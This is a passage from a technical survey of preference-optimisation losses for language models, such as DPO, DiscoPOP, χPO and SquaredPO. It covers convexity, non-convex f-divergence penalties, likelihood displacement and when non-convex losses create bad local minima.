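The loss has a local minimum at a margin of −0.119 and a local maximum at 0.072, so it is not convex, quasi-convex or decreasing, and Zhou and colleagues' theorem does not cover it. All margins start at zero, where the loss slopes upwards. Gradient descent on a single pair would therefore lower the margin, making the rejected answer relatively more likely, until it got stuck at −0.119. When a model trains on many pairs, updates from other pairs can push the margin past the local maximum.

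DiscoPOP also distorts probabilities somewhat. For a 70–30 split among annotators its best margin is 1.13, which the sigmoid converts to 0.755.

Even so, Lu and colleagues found that DiscoPOP matched or outperformed DPO on tasks not used in the search, including following instructions, summarising posts and writing positive film reviews. They also reported that training had difficulty converging when β was 0.01 or less, or 2.5 or more, probably because they had run the search only at β = 0.05. The hump may also contribute, but they did not test a version of the loss without it.

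*Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization* (Alfano et al., 2024) searches a more structured family of objectives, each determined by a function called a mirror map. Particular mirror maps give DPO and ORPO. The paper uses an evolutionary algorithm to find losses for simulated robots learning from noisy or mixed-quality preferences. The new losses outperform both methods on several tasks, and one also beats ORPO at training a language model on mixed-quality data. These results show that the best objective depends on the data, but they do not identify non-convexity as the reason.

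The table shows which source applies to each method when every whole answer has its own score.

| Objective | Loss | Convex in the margin? | Convex in whole-answer scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−m)) | Yes | Yes |
| SLiC (hinge part) | max(0, 1 − m) | Yes | Yes |
| GPO | Any convex f(m) with f'(0) < 0 | Yes, by definition | Yes |
| Savage loss in Tang and colleagues' list | (1 − σ(m))² | No | No, because of the loss |
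| SimPO | log(1 + e^(−m)), length-averaged margin | Yes | Not always if the chosen answer is longer, because of the margin |
| ORPO | Supervised loss + λ log(1 + e^(−m)), log-odds margin | Yes | Not with three or more answers, because of the margin |
| KTO | 1 − σ(v) or σ(v), single answers | No, in v | No, because of both |
| DiscoPOP | Logistic and exponential blend | No | No, because of the loss |

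None of these objectives is convex in the logits when the model generates text token by token, because they all still contain the normalisers for the later tokens of a rejected or undesirable answer.

### The quasi-convex family and its limits

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, widen GPO in two ways. They allow the loss to be quasi-convex instead of convex, and they let another increasing function μ replace the logarithm in DPO's log-ratios. The loss for a pair is

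ψ( μ[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − μ[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)], λ ),

where ψ is a differentiable function that is quasi-convex in its first argument and λ is a parameter such as β. DPO uses the logarithm for μ and the logistic loss for ψ. Other choices of μ correspond to penalties other than the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Savage loss belongs to the family, since it is decreasing and therefore has no hump.

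Hu and colleagues think the family includes essentially all reasonable losses of this form, and they call it "nonsensical" to include losses with several minima. DiscoPOP has the same form but falls outside the family because of its hump. Lu and colleagues report good results for it, which counts against that judgment. SimPO, ORPO and KTO also fall outside the family, but because they do not compare the two answers through the same function of π/π_ref.

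The main result about this family concerns a reference model that is already optimal on some prompts and poor on others. Hu and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions about the labelled answers, that if minimising a loss in the family moves the policy closer to optimal on the poor prompts, it also moves the policy away from optimal on the good ones.

This happens because the loss measures the policy only relative to the reference model. When the two are equal, the first argument of ψ is zero, whatever people prefer. For a margin loss, the slope of the expected loss at that point is (2η − 1)φ'(0), where η is the share of people who prefer the first answer. Unless people are evenly split, the slope is nonzero, so training moves the policy.

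For example, suppose 70 per cent of people prefer the first of two answers and the reference model already gives it a probability of 0.7. DPO raises this to 0.845 with β = 1, and to 0.9999 with β = 0.1. If each answer's probability should equal its share of the votes, DPO has made a good policy worse. But DPO's stated goal is to increase reward starting from the reference model, and by that standard 0.845 is correct for β = 1. How serious the result is depends on which goal the developer has.

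Under Hu and colleagues' stricter criterion for varying β, the policy should move from the reference model at one extreme to the optimal policy at the other. With a uniform reference model and the same 70–30 split, DPO gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.521 at β = 10, 0.7 at β = 1 and 0.9998 at β = 0.1. Because the probability continues past 0.7 towards 1, DPO meets only their weaker criterion, under which the policy may end up always giving the most popular answer.

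Neither limit depends on whether the loss is convex. Replacing the logistic loss with a non-convex loss from the same family would not remove the slope at zero if φ'(0) is negative. Hu and colleagues instead design losses that depend directly on the policy. In their experiments, these losses achieved higher win rates than DPO and related methods.

### When people judge by several objectives

In the cases so far, a developer could always get a convex loss by choosing a suitable φ and a suitable way of scoring answers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which log loss cannot be convex.

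They consider a person who compares two courses of action by several criteria, such as the speed and safety of a self-driving car. The person can respond that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable, meaning that each is better in some respect. With d criteria, the difference between the options is a list δ of d numbers, and a choice model assigns a probability to each response given δ.

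Drago and colleagues require a choice model to behave sensibly in extreme cases:

- If one option is far better on every criterion, the most likely response is that it is better.
- If the options are equal on every criterion, the most likely response is that they are equally good.
- If each option is far better on at least one criterion, the most likely response is that they are incomparable.

They prove that with two or more criteria, no model that meets these requirements has a negative log-likelihood that is convex in δ for all four responses.

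The proof uses only one line through the space of differences. With two criteria, take δ = (x, −x), so the first option is better by x on one criterion and worse by x on the other. At both ends of the line, "incomparable" must be the most likely of the four responses, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its negative log-likelihood is finite. A convex function with finite limits at both ends of a line must be constant, so "incomparable" has the same probability, p, everywhere on the line, including at x = 0.

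At x = 0, "equally good" must have probability above p, so p is below 1/2. If "equally good" kept a positive probability at one end, convexity would prevent its probability from falling between x = 0 and that end, so it would still be above p there. But "incomparable" must be the most likely response at each end, so "equally good" must fall to zero at both. The two "better" responses then have total probability 1 − p there. Each must be below p, so each is above 1 − 2p, which is positive. By the same argument as before, both are constant along the line. With three of the four probabilities constant, the fourth is too, so "equally good" has probability zero everywhere. But it must be the most likely response at x = 0, which is a contradiction.

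The requirements in the middle of the line conflict with those at both ends. The result fails for two criteria if the "equally good" response is removed, because a softmax can then satisfy the remaining requirements and have a convex negative log-likelihood. This softmax gives the two "better" responses scores of (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 and −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2, and gives "incomparable" a small positive constant.

The proposition is about log loss, but switching to squared error would not remove the non-convexity. Squared error between probabilities is bounded, and a bounded convex function on a line is constant, so the loss could be convex along a line only if the predicted probabilities did not change along it.

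Drago and colleagues extend Bradley–Terry to a softmax over four responses, in which the score for "incomparable" increases with the spread of the numbers in δ. The scores for the other three responses are linear or constant, and their negative log-likelihoods are convex. The negative log-likelihood for "incomparable" is one convex function minus another, the same structure as DPO's token-by-token margin. With a single criterion and no "equally good" or "incomparable" responses, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry and the non-convexity disappears.

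Non-convexity matters more in this model when people answer "incomparable" more often. For utilities that are linear in known features, Drago and colleagues bound the error of the global minimum by a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Their bound for a local minimum adds a term proportional to the probability of an "incomparable" response, which more data does not reduce.

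With two criteria, an algorithm can avoid local minima. The spread of two numbers is proportional to the absolute value of their difference, which is linear once the sign of the difference is fixed. Fixing the sign for every "incomparable" comparison divides the parameter space into regions where the loss is convex. The algorithm can solve the convex problem in every region and keep the best solution. For a fixed number of features, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of comparisons. Drago and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists for three or more criteria.

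## Can the penalty for leaving the reference model be non-convex?

The penalty can be non-convex, although this can make the best policy harder to identify. DPO derives its margin from a penalty on departures from the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach et al., 2026) proves that some non-convex penalties also lead to a DPO-style loss. The penalty's convexity is separate from that of the margin loss φ. In the methods below, φ is always DPO's logistic loss, and the penalty changes only the formula for the margin m.

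### From the penalty to the margin

Let u(y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. An f-divergence is a penalty of the form

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = the sum over all answers y of π_ref(y|x) · f(u(y)), where f(1) = 0.

Choosing f(t) = t log t gives DPO's Kullback–Leibler penalty. Choosing f(t) = −log t gives the forward version, which swaps the two models.

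Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, put a general f-divergence into DPO's goal, so that the policy maximises its average reward minus β D_f. At the best policy, shifting a little probability between two answers must bring no gain. So r(x, y) − β f'(u(y)) has the same value for every answer with positive probability, and

r(x, y) = β f'(u(y)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

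The constant cancels between the two answers in a pair, which leaves the margin

m = β f'(u_w) − β f'(u_l),

where u_w and u_l are the ratios for the chosen and rejected answers. Wang and colleagues call the method f-DPO. For f(t) = t log t, f'(t) is log t + 1, the ones cancel, and the margin is DPO's.

The choice of f affects what the model learns. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The Kullback–Leibler penalty gave the highest alignment accuracy, 67.2 per cent, but the least varied answers. Its forward version gave the most varied answers, with an accuracy of 54.3 per cent.

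### What convexity of f was supposed to secure

The usual definition of an f-divergence requires f to be convex, partly so that the penalty is never negative. The ratios u(y) average to 1 under the reference model, so by Jensen's inequality the average of a convex f is at least f(1) = 0 (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014, *Information Measures*). But any f that is never negative also gives a non-negative penalty, even if it isn't convex.

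Strict convexity also makes the best policy unique, because the average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and subtracting a strictly convex penalty leaves a strictly concave objective. It makes f' strictly increasing as well, so each value of f' corresponds to a single ratio u, which is why Wang and colleagues required f' to be invertible. They also required f' to be undefined at zero, which rules out policies that give any answer zero probability.

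### The condition that replaces convexity

Pipano and colleagues call f "DPO-inducing" if putting any optimal policy into the Bradley–Terry model yields the f-DPO loss. Suppose f is continuous, with a continuous derivative for t > 0, and f'(t) approaches a limit, possibly infinite, as t falls to 0. Then f is DPO-inducing if and only if that limit is −∞.

The proof first shows that the best policy gives every answer a positive probability. If a policy gave some answer zero probability, we could move a tiny probability ε to it from another answer. The average reward and the penalty on the answer that lost probability would each change by an amount approximately proportional to ε. But if f is infinitely steep at zero, the penalty on the answer that gained probability would fall by more than any fixed multiple of ε. The move would therefore improve the policy, so the original policy could not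 have been the best. Once all probabilities are positive, the reward formula follows from the first derivatives alone. Neither step uses convexity, which is a condition on the second derivative.

A more general version of the theorem covers functions whose slope has no limit at zero. If f(0) is infinite, f is DPO-inducing. If f(0) is finite, f is DPO-inducing exactly when (f(t) − f(0))/t has no lower bound near zero.

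The chi-squared divergence, f(t) = (t − 1)²/2, is convex but fails the test because its slope at zero is −1. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and β is 1. If the policy gives the better answer a probability p, the reward formula gives a reward difference of 4p − 2, which is at most 2. The best policy is p = 1 for every larger difference, so the difference can no longer be recovered from the policy.

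Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* by adding the Kullback–Leibler penalty to the chi-squared one. In their method, χPO, f(t) is (t − 1)²/2 + t log t, and f'(t) is t + log t. They wanted to prevent over-optimisation, in which a model gets worse during training because it exploits errors in rewards learned from limited data. If rewards range from 0 to R, the largest ratio u the best policy can have grows like 1 + R/β under χPO but like exp(R/β) under DPO. For R/β = 10, these expressions equal 11 and about 22,000.

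Huang and colleagues prove that χPO competes with any policy whose answers the data cover well. The guarantee assumes that the model class contains the best policy under their penalty and that the implied differences in rewards are bounded. DPO's error can instead depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. Both χPO and DPO use a convex f, so χPO's advantage does not come from non-convexity.

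### Likelihood displacement

Pipano and colleagues wanted a penalty that would also reduce likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer loses probability even though the training loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement for a dataset as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. If the probability of the chosen answer falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and that of the rejected one from 0.2 to 0.01, the margin rises from 0 to 2.3β. The remaining 0.89 of the probability is then on answers outside the pair. This shift is harmless if those answers are as good as the chosen one, but they may not be.

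Razin and colleagues produced displacement by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals over harmful answers, but its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

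"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" traces displacement to pairs of answers that the model represents similarly, since lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. Removing such pairs from the data prevented the drop in refusals more effectively than adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers. Displacement therefore depends on the data and the network as well as on the penalty.

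### Where f has its minimum

Pipano and colleagues connect displacement to the value of t that minimizes f. They consider a second training goal, in which the penalty covers only answers in the preference data. They prove that if f is DPO-inducing, this goal leads to the same f-DPO loss as the original one. So nothing in the loss shows that the penalty should also apply to answers that nobody compared.

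Suppose f has a unique minimum at c, where c is at most 1, and some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward as every answer in it. Then every optimal policy for the second goal gives each answer in the data at most c times its reference probability. If an answer's probability were higher than that, moving the excess to the outside answer would lower the penalty without lowering the average reward.

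DPO's penalty, t log t, has slope log t + 1, so its minimum is at t = 1/e. Under the second goal, every answer in the data, chosen or rejected, therefore keeps at most 37 per cent of its reference probability. Pipano and colleagues conclude that the minimum must be at 1 or above to avoid displacement. They have not shown that this necessary condition is sufficient. If the minimum is at 1, the theorem guarantees only that these probabilities do not rise, so they can still fall.

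| Penalty | f(t) | Infinitely steep at zero? | Convex? | Minimum of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (DPO) | t log t | Yes | Yes | 0.368 |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)²/2 | No | Yes | 1 |
| χPO | (t − 1)²/2 + t log t | Yes | Yes | 0.567 |
| SquaredPO | (log t)²/2 | Yes | No | 1 |

However, functions with different minima can give the same loss. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f moves the minimum but keeps f(1) at zero. It does not change the full penalty, because the ratios average to 1, and it shifts f' by a constant that cancels in the margin. For example, t log t − t + 1 gives exactly the DPO loss and has its minimum at 1, so it passes the test. The function (log t)²/2 + 10(t − 1) gives exactly the SquaredPO loss and has its minimum at 0.17, so it fails. The location of the minimum therefore cannot explain why one loss displaces less than another. Any explanation has to involve the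 curvature of f, which adding a multiple of t − 1 does not change.

### SquaredPO

SquaredPO is the method that Pipano and colleagues built from f(t) = (log t)²/2. Since f'(t) = (log t)/t, its margin is

m = β (log u_w)/u_w − β (log u_l)/u_l.

This is DPO's margin with β replaced by β/u for each answer. Pipano and colleagues argue that when a chosen answer's probability drops, its effective β rises and counteracts the drop.

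The second derivative of f is (1 − log t)/t², which is negative when t is above e, or about 2.718. So f is non-convex where the policy makes an answer more than 2.7 times as likely as the reference model does. Above that ratio f' decreases, so training pushes the probability of a chosen answer back down and the probability of a rejected answer further up, because both changes increase the margin.

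The best policy is also no longer the only one that fits the preferences. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 1 per cent and answer B 99 per cent, with β = 1. The margin of A over B is 0.357 whether the policy gives A a probability of 2, 5.7 or 14.8 per cent. All three policies predict that 59 per cent of people prefer A, so they have the same loss. If A's reward is 0.357 and B's is zero, the average reward minus the penalty is 0.0047, 0.0040 and 0.0054 respectively. The best policy therefore gives A 14.8 per cent, but training that starts from the reference model reaches 2 per cent first and stops there. With a convex f that meets the slope condition, only one policy would fit.

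### What the experiments found

Pipano and colleagues compared SquaredPO with DPO and χPO by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with preferred and rejected summaries. They trained for four epochs, or passes through the data. GPT-4 then judged each trained model's summaries of 512 held-out posts against the reference model's. The table gives each method's win rate in per cent.

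| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7 | 51.2 ± 0.8 | 51.8 ± 1.0 |
| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1 | 48.9 ± 1.1 | 45.0 ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7 | 48.3 ± 1.1 | 34.7 ± 1.3 |

After one epoch, the three methods were nearly equal on two general benchmarks, with length-controlled win rates of 29.2 to 29.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and scores of 7.90 to 7.93 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. With further training, DPO got much worse but SquaredPO did not.

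The probability of chosen answers still fell under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO, and the most extreme drops disappeared. Among the chosen answers whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6 per cent kept falling in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.2 per cent under SquaredPO. With a smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, and the UltraFeedback dataset, the figures were 35.6 per cent for DPO and 1.6 per cent for SquaredPO.

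These results show that SquaredPO stays closer to the reference model, but they don't show that non-convexity is the reason. All three methods used β = 0.01, a common setting for DPO, but the same β restrains the model much more in SquaredPO. If the chosen answer keeps its reference probability, SquaredPO reaches a margin of 5 when the rejected answer falls to about 0.009 times its reference probability, while DPO needs it to fall by a factor of e⁵⁰⁰. SquaredPO's training signal therefore weakens after a much smaller change to the model. Its win rates fit this explanation, since they are all close to 50 per cent, which means its answers were neither much better nor much worse than the reference model's. Comparing SquaredPO with DPO at a range of larger values of β would help to separate the effect of the penalty's shape from that of its strength.

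Answers that lose probability have ratios below 1, where SquaredPO's f is convex. A developer could keep (log t)²/2 up to t = 2 and continue it with a convex curve. The new function would be convex everywhere, with the same steep slope near zero and the same minimum at 1. Comparing it with SquaredPO would directly test whether the non-convex part matters.

Pipano and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They measured performance with one model and one dataset, using only LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They tested one non-convex f and did not compare it with other variants of DPO. Their theory of displacement describes optimal policies, not the path that training takes. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (2026) studies that path and finds that many preference objectives push the model in the same directions and differ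 only in how strongly they weight each one. For example, apart from a factor that both answers share, SquaredPO multiplies DPO's weight on each answer's log-probability by (1 − log u)/u. This multiplier is 1 at the start of training, 3.4 when an answer has lost half its probability, and negative once u exceeds e.

### Why Zhou and colleagues' framework excludes these penalties

Zhou and colleagues require the penalty to be the regret of a proper loss, which makes it a Bregman divergence. Jiao and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only Bregman divergence that is also an f-divergence with a convex f. Zhou and colleagues' framework therefore includes DPO but excludes χPO and the other convex versions of f-DPO. They acknowledge this and call it an open problem.

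Jiao and colleagues' theorem does not cover SquaredPO, because its f is not convex, but a simpler argument shows that SquaredPO's penalty is not a regret either. A regret is always convex in the true distribution. Here the policy takes the place of the true distribution, so the penalty would have to be convex in the policy. The average reward minus a convex penalty cannot have separate peaks. With SquaredPO's penalty, in the example with answers A and B, it has one peak at 2 per cent and a higher one at 14.8 per cent.

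SquaredPO's penalty is still lowest when the policy equals the reference model, because (log t)² is zero at t = 1 and positive everywhere else. This is the property that motivated Zhou and colleagues' requirement.

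## When does a non-convex loss create bad local minima?

At a single input, the expected value of a strictly proper loss is quasi-convex and has only one minimum. But a sum of quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex, so the total loss over many inputs can have a bad local minimum, where every small step raises the loss even though the loss is much lower elsewhere. With linear scores and plenty of data, this can happen only if no parameters fit all the preference probabilities.

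### Two pairs and one parameter

Suppose each answer has one measurable feature, and the margin is θ times the difference in that feature between the chosen and rejected answers. In one pair the chosen answer has 1 unit more of the feature, and in another it has 10 units less. The margins are then θ and −10θ. With squared error and a sigmoid, (1 − σ(m))², the total loss is

σ(−θ)² + σ(10θ)².

The first term always falls as θ grows and the second always rises, so each is quasi-convex. The table compares their sum with the total logistic loss on the same pairs.

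| θ | Squared error, total | Slope | Logistic loss, total | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.317 | −0.02 | 0.925 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 2.25 | 1.386 | 4.50 |
| 0.467 | 1.130 | 0.00 | 5.166 | 9.52 |
| 1 | 1.072 | −0.105 | 10.313 | 9.73 |
| 3 | 1.002 | −0.004 | 30.049 | 9.95 |

Total squared error has its minimum of 0.316 at θ = −0.195. As θ increases from there, the error rises to a peak at θ = 0.467 and then falls towards 1. Gradient descent with small steps reaches the minimum if it starts below 0.467, but from any higher start θ grows without limit. The logistic loss has a single minimum, at θ = −0.281, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point.

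The slope of each pair's loss explains the difference. At θ = 1, the model ranks the second pair very badly, with a margin of −10. Under squared error, that pair pulls θ down with a slope of only 0.0009, while the first pair pushes it up with a slope of 0.106. Under the logistic loss, the second pair's slope is 10 and the first pair's is 0.27.

This valley is not a local minimum in the ordinary sense, because θ never converges. *Certifying the absence of spurious local minima at infinity* (2023) studies such valleys and shows that a deep network with one sigmoid neuron per layer has none when it is fitted to a single example with squared error.

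Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, can turn the valley into an ordinary local minimum. Adding 0.001θ² to the total loss creates one at θ = 2.85, with a loss of 1.01. A stronger penalty of 0.1θ² removes this false minimum and moves the good one only slightly, from θ = −0.195 to −0.187.

Both solutions rank one of the two pairs wrongly, so they have the same ranking accuracy, but they differ in confidence. The model gives the actual choices probabilities of 0.45 and 0.88 at θ = −0.195, and 0.95 and about 4 in 10 trillion at θ = 2.85.

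With more than one parameter, a sum can fail to be quasi-convex and still have no false minimum. *Beyond Convexity* (Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) gives the example σ(a) + σ(b), where a and b range from −10 to 10. The sum is 1.14 at both (2.77, −1.39) and (−1.39, 2.77) but 1.33 halfway between them, so it is not quasi-convex. But lowering either a or b while holding the other fixed always lowers the sum, so its only minimum is at the corner (−10, −10).

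### Exponentially many minima for one neuron

The two-pair example has one bad local minimum. Auer and colleagues showed how to construct data that gives a single sigmoid neuron many of them under squared error. Each data point has an input x and a target y strictly between 0 and 1. As a function of the weight w, the error (σ(wx) − y)² has a dip where σ(wx) = y and is almost flat far from it.

The total error can have as many local minima as there are examples, because we can add examples one at a time so that each creates a new minimum. If the total error of the existing examples has n local minima, all at positive weights, we can add an example with the same target and a very large input. Its error has a narrow dip close to w = 0. The weight barely changes across this dip, so the total error of the old examples barely changes there either, and the dip creates a new local minimum in the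 total. At the old minima, the new example's error is almost constant, so those minima remain and the total now has n + 1.

With n examples and d weights, where d divides n, we can split the examples into d equal groups, each using a different single input. The total error is then a sum of d functions, each of a different weight, so every combination of their local minima is a local minimum of the total. This gives (n/d)^d local minima, or 25 for ten examples and two weights.

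The proof relies on very large inputs, but Auer and colleagues point out that false minima also appear with moderate ones. In one of their examples, the inputs are 10 and 0.7 and the targets are 0.55 and 0.25. The total error has its lowest value, 0.064, near w = 0.01 and a false minimum of 0.30 near w = −1.57.

The construction carries over to preference data when many people judge the same pair and their votes are split. If 55 per cent prefer the first answer, the expected squared error is (σ(v) − 0.55)² plus a constant, where v is the first answer's score minus the second's. This loss has a dip where σ(v) = 0.55. The loss on a single label has no dip, because the label is 0 or 1 and the error keeps falling as σ(v) approaches it.

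With weight decay, even unanimous pairs can produce exponentially many local minima. Repeating the two-pair example for each of ten features gives 20 pairs, and their total loss has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 local minima, with values from 3.2 to 10.1.

Auer and colleagues' construction works for a wide class of losses that are continuous and bounded in the score. The logistic loss is unbounded, and its sum over any set of examples is convex.

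They also prove that there are no false minima when the data are noise-free, meaning that some weight vector w₀ reproduces every target exactly. Along any straight line from w₀, each prediction either stays at its target or moves steadily away from it, so the total error never falls. Any other minimum must therefore have zero error too. The result does not apply to the example with inputs 10 and 0.7, because no single weight gives both 0.55 and 0.25.

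### With a well-specified model there is no false minimum

Preference labels are never free of noise in this sense, because people disagree, but the model only has to fit the average label for each pair. A model class is well-specified if it contains the true preference probabilities. For linear scores, let x be the features of y₁ minus those of y₂, and let the score be θ·x. The model is well-specified if some θ\* makes q(θ\*·x) equal to the share of people who prefer y₁ for every pair.

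Take any strictly proper loss with a smooth, strictly increasing inverse link q and a positive weight function. On a single pair, the slope of its expected value in the score is the error of the prediction times a positive factor, which we can call k. The gradient of the objective over the whole population of pairs is therefore the average of

(q(θ·x) − q(θ\*·x)) · k(θ·x) · x.

Now take the inner product of this gradient with θ − θ\*. The result is the average of

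(q(θ·x) − q(θ\*·x)) · k(θ·x) · (θ·x − θ\*·x).

Since q is increasing, the first and last factors always have the same sign, so no term is negative. At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so this average is zero, and every term must be zero except on a set of pairs with probability zero. Outside that set, θ·x = θ\*·x, so every stationary point predicts the right probabilities and is a global minimum. If the feature differences span all directions, θ\* is the only stationary point.

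This argument does not use convexity. *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2016) gives the argument for squared error, and the same steps work for the other strictly proper losses.

The inner product also rules out valleys at infinity, because a sufficiently small step against the gradient never takes θ further from θ\*.

The two-pair example shows the effect of split votes. Suppose many people judge both pairs and θ\* = −0.2. Then 45 per cent prefer the answer with 1 unit more in the first pair, and 88 per cent prefer the answer with 10 units less in the second. At θ = 3, the model predicts 95 per cent for the first pair instead of 45. The loss on that pair now has a slope of 0.045, which pushes θ down, whereas previously it pushed θ up. This removes the bad local minimum, even though the second pair still has almost no influence.

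If some θ ranks every pair correctly, a strictly decreasing φ whose slope is never zero has no stationary point, because moving in the direction of that θ lowers the loss on every pair. But descent can still fail to bring the loss close to zero. Take two pairs with feature differences (chosen minus rejected) of (1, 0) and (−10, 1). The parameters (1, 11) give both pairs a margin of 1, and scaling them up brings the total loss as close to zero as we like. But if descent on squared error with a sigmoid starts at (1, 0), the first parameter keeps growing while the second hardly moves. The margin of the second pair then goes to −∞, and the total loss approaches 1.

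### How much data is enough?

The objective on a real dataset differs from the population objective because the dataset is only a sample. Mei and colleagues prove that the good behaviour carries over if the sample is large enough. They use squared error on a sigmoid or a similar function of a linear score, with labels of 0 or 1. Their theorem assumes that the model is well-specified, and that the features average zero, span all directions and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. It also limits the search to parameters of length at most r and assumes that the true parameters have length at most r/3. In preference data, the feature differences average zero if the order of the two answers is random.

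Under these assumptions, there is a constant C such that, with d parameters and n ≥ C·d·log d examples, the training objective has exactly one local minimum in the region with high probability. This minimum lies within a constant times √(d log n / n) of the true parameters. Gradient descent with a small fixed step size converges to it from any starting point within 2r/3 of the true parameters, and the distance to the minimum shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step.

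The proof compares the gradients of the population and sample objectives. Outside a small ball around θ\*, the norm of the population gradient is greater than some positive constant. If the sample is large enough, the sample gradient differs from the population gradient by less than half that constant everywhere, so the sample gradient can't be zero outside the ball. Inside the ball, the population objective curves upwards in every direction, and with enough data the sample objective does too, so the sample objective has only one minimum there.

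The requirement on n is close to the best possible in d, because fewer than d binary labels cannot determine d parameters. But C also depends on r, because the proof's lower bound on the gradient contains the square of the sigmoid's smallest slope in the relevant range. That slope is 0.0025 at a score of 6, so the theorem can require a very large sample when the search region includes extreme scores.

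Mei and colleagues also treat models with more parameters than examples. They assume that only s of the true parameters are nonzero, and add a penalty on the sum of the parameters' absolute values. With bounded features and a suitable penalty, a number of examples proportional to s·log² d is enough for a unique local minimum. They do not prove that an algorithm finds it quickly.

In *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, Montanari and Saeed (2026) remove the factor log d from the first theorem's requirement, but they need stronger assumptions. They assume normally distributed features and let n and d grow with n/d fixed. They derive a formula that bounds how fast the expected number of local minima grows. If the population objective has a unique minimum, there is typically a constant value of n/d above which all well-behaved local minima have the same statistical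 properties, such as the same estimation error. They expect but have not proved that only one minimum then remains.

Montanari and Saeed tested both sides of the threshold by fitting a linear regression with the Tukey loss, which stops growing once a prediction misses by more than a set amount. The model had 200 parameters, and a small share of the data had errors ten times larger than the rest. For each of 30 datasets, they ran gradient descent from 30 random starting points. All the runs on a dataset ended in the same place when there was enough data per parameter, but far apart when there was less. They conjecture an exact threshold, which is lower than the ratio their proof requires.

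### Descent across flat regions

An objective without false minima can still be slow to minimise if it has large flat regions. Hazan and colleagues deal with this by using normalised gradient descent, which always takes a step of the same length in the downhill direction, however small the gradient is.

"Beyond Convexity: Stochastic Quasi-Convex Optimization" proves that normalized gradient descent, which takes downhill steps of fixed length, gets within ε of the lowest loss under a condition weaker than quasi-convexity. At every point, either the loss is already within ε of its lowest value, or the gradient is nonzero and the downhill direction is at most 90 degrees from the direction of every point in a ball around the minimum. The ball has radius ε/κ, where κ depends on the objective. If each step also has length ε/κ, the squared distance to the minimum falls by at least (ε/κ)² per step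 while the loss is more than ε above its lowest value. Starting at distance D from the minimum, the method therefore needs at most κ²D²/ε² steps to get within ε of the lowest loss.

Squared error with a sigmoid satisfies the condition if some parameter vector fits every target exactly. For inputs of length at most 1 and parameters of length at most W, κ is e^W. The guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of parameters grows, but it is loose. With W = 3, D = 3 and ε = 0.1, it allows about 360,000 steps.

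When the labels are noisy but the model is well-specified, Hazan and colleagues estimate each gradient from a batch of examples. They prove that a batch size proportional to 1/ε² is sufficient and that a batch of 0.2/ε examples can be too small, even for convex losses. In their counterexample, the loss slopes gently one way on most examples and steeply the other way on a few. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent averages these slopes correctly over time. With normalised steps, a small batch usually contains none of the steep examples, so the algorithm moves a full step in the wrong direction.

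Normalised steps would not help in the two-pair example. Above θ = 0.467 the downhill direction is wrong, so they would only take θ to infinity faster. Training often uses the optimiser Adam, which rescales steps separately for each parameter. Adam can also speed up progress across flat regions, but Hazan and colleagues' guarantee does not cover it.

### Where training starts

If an objective has several minima, the starting point largely determines which one descent reaches. Suppose we draw each parameter's starting value from a standard normal distribution in the ten copies of the two-pair example. Each parameter has a 68 per cent chance of starting on the good side of the peak, so all ten do so only 2 per cent of the time. Starting every parameter at zero always leads to the best minimum.

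*On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) extends Auer and colleagues' construction to a single neuron with a ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. It proves that on some datasets, the chance of starting in a suboptimal valley approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of inputs grows.

DPO starts with every margin at zero rather than at a random point. Squared error with a sigmoid is close to its steepest there, so no pair starts on the flat part of the loss. The first step also has the same direction under all smooth margin losses that fit the Bradley–Terry model, because each loss has the same slope for every pair at a margin of zero.

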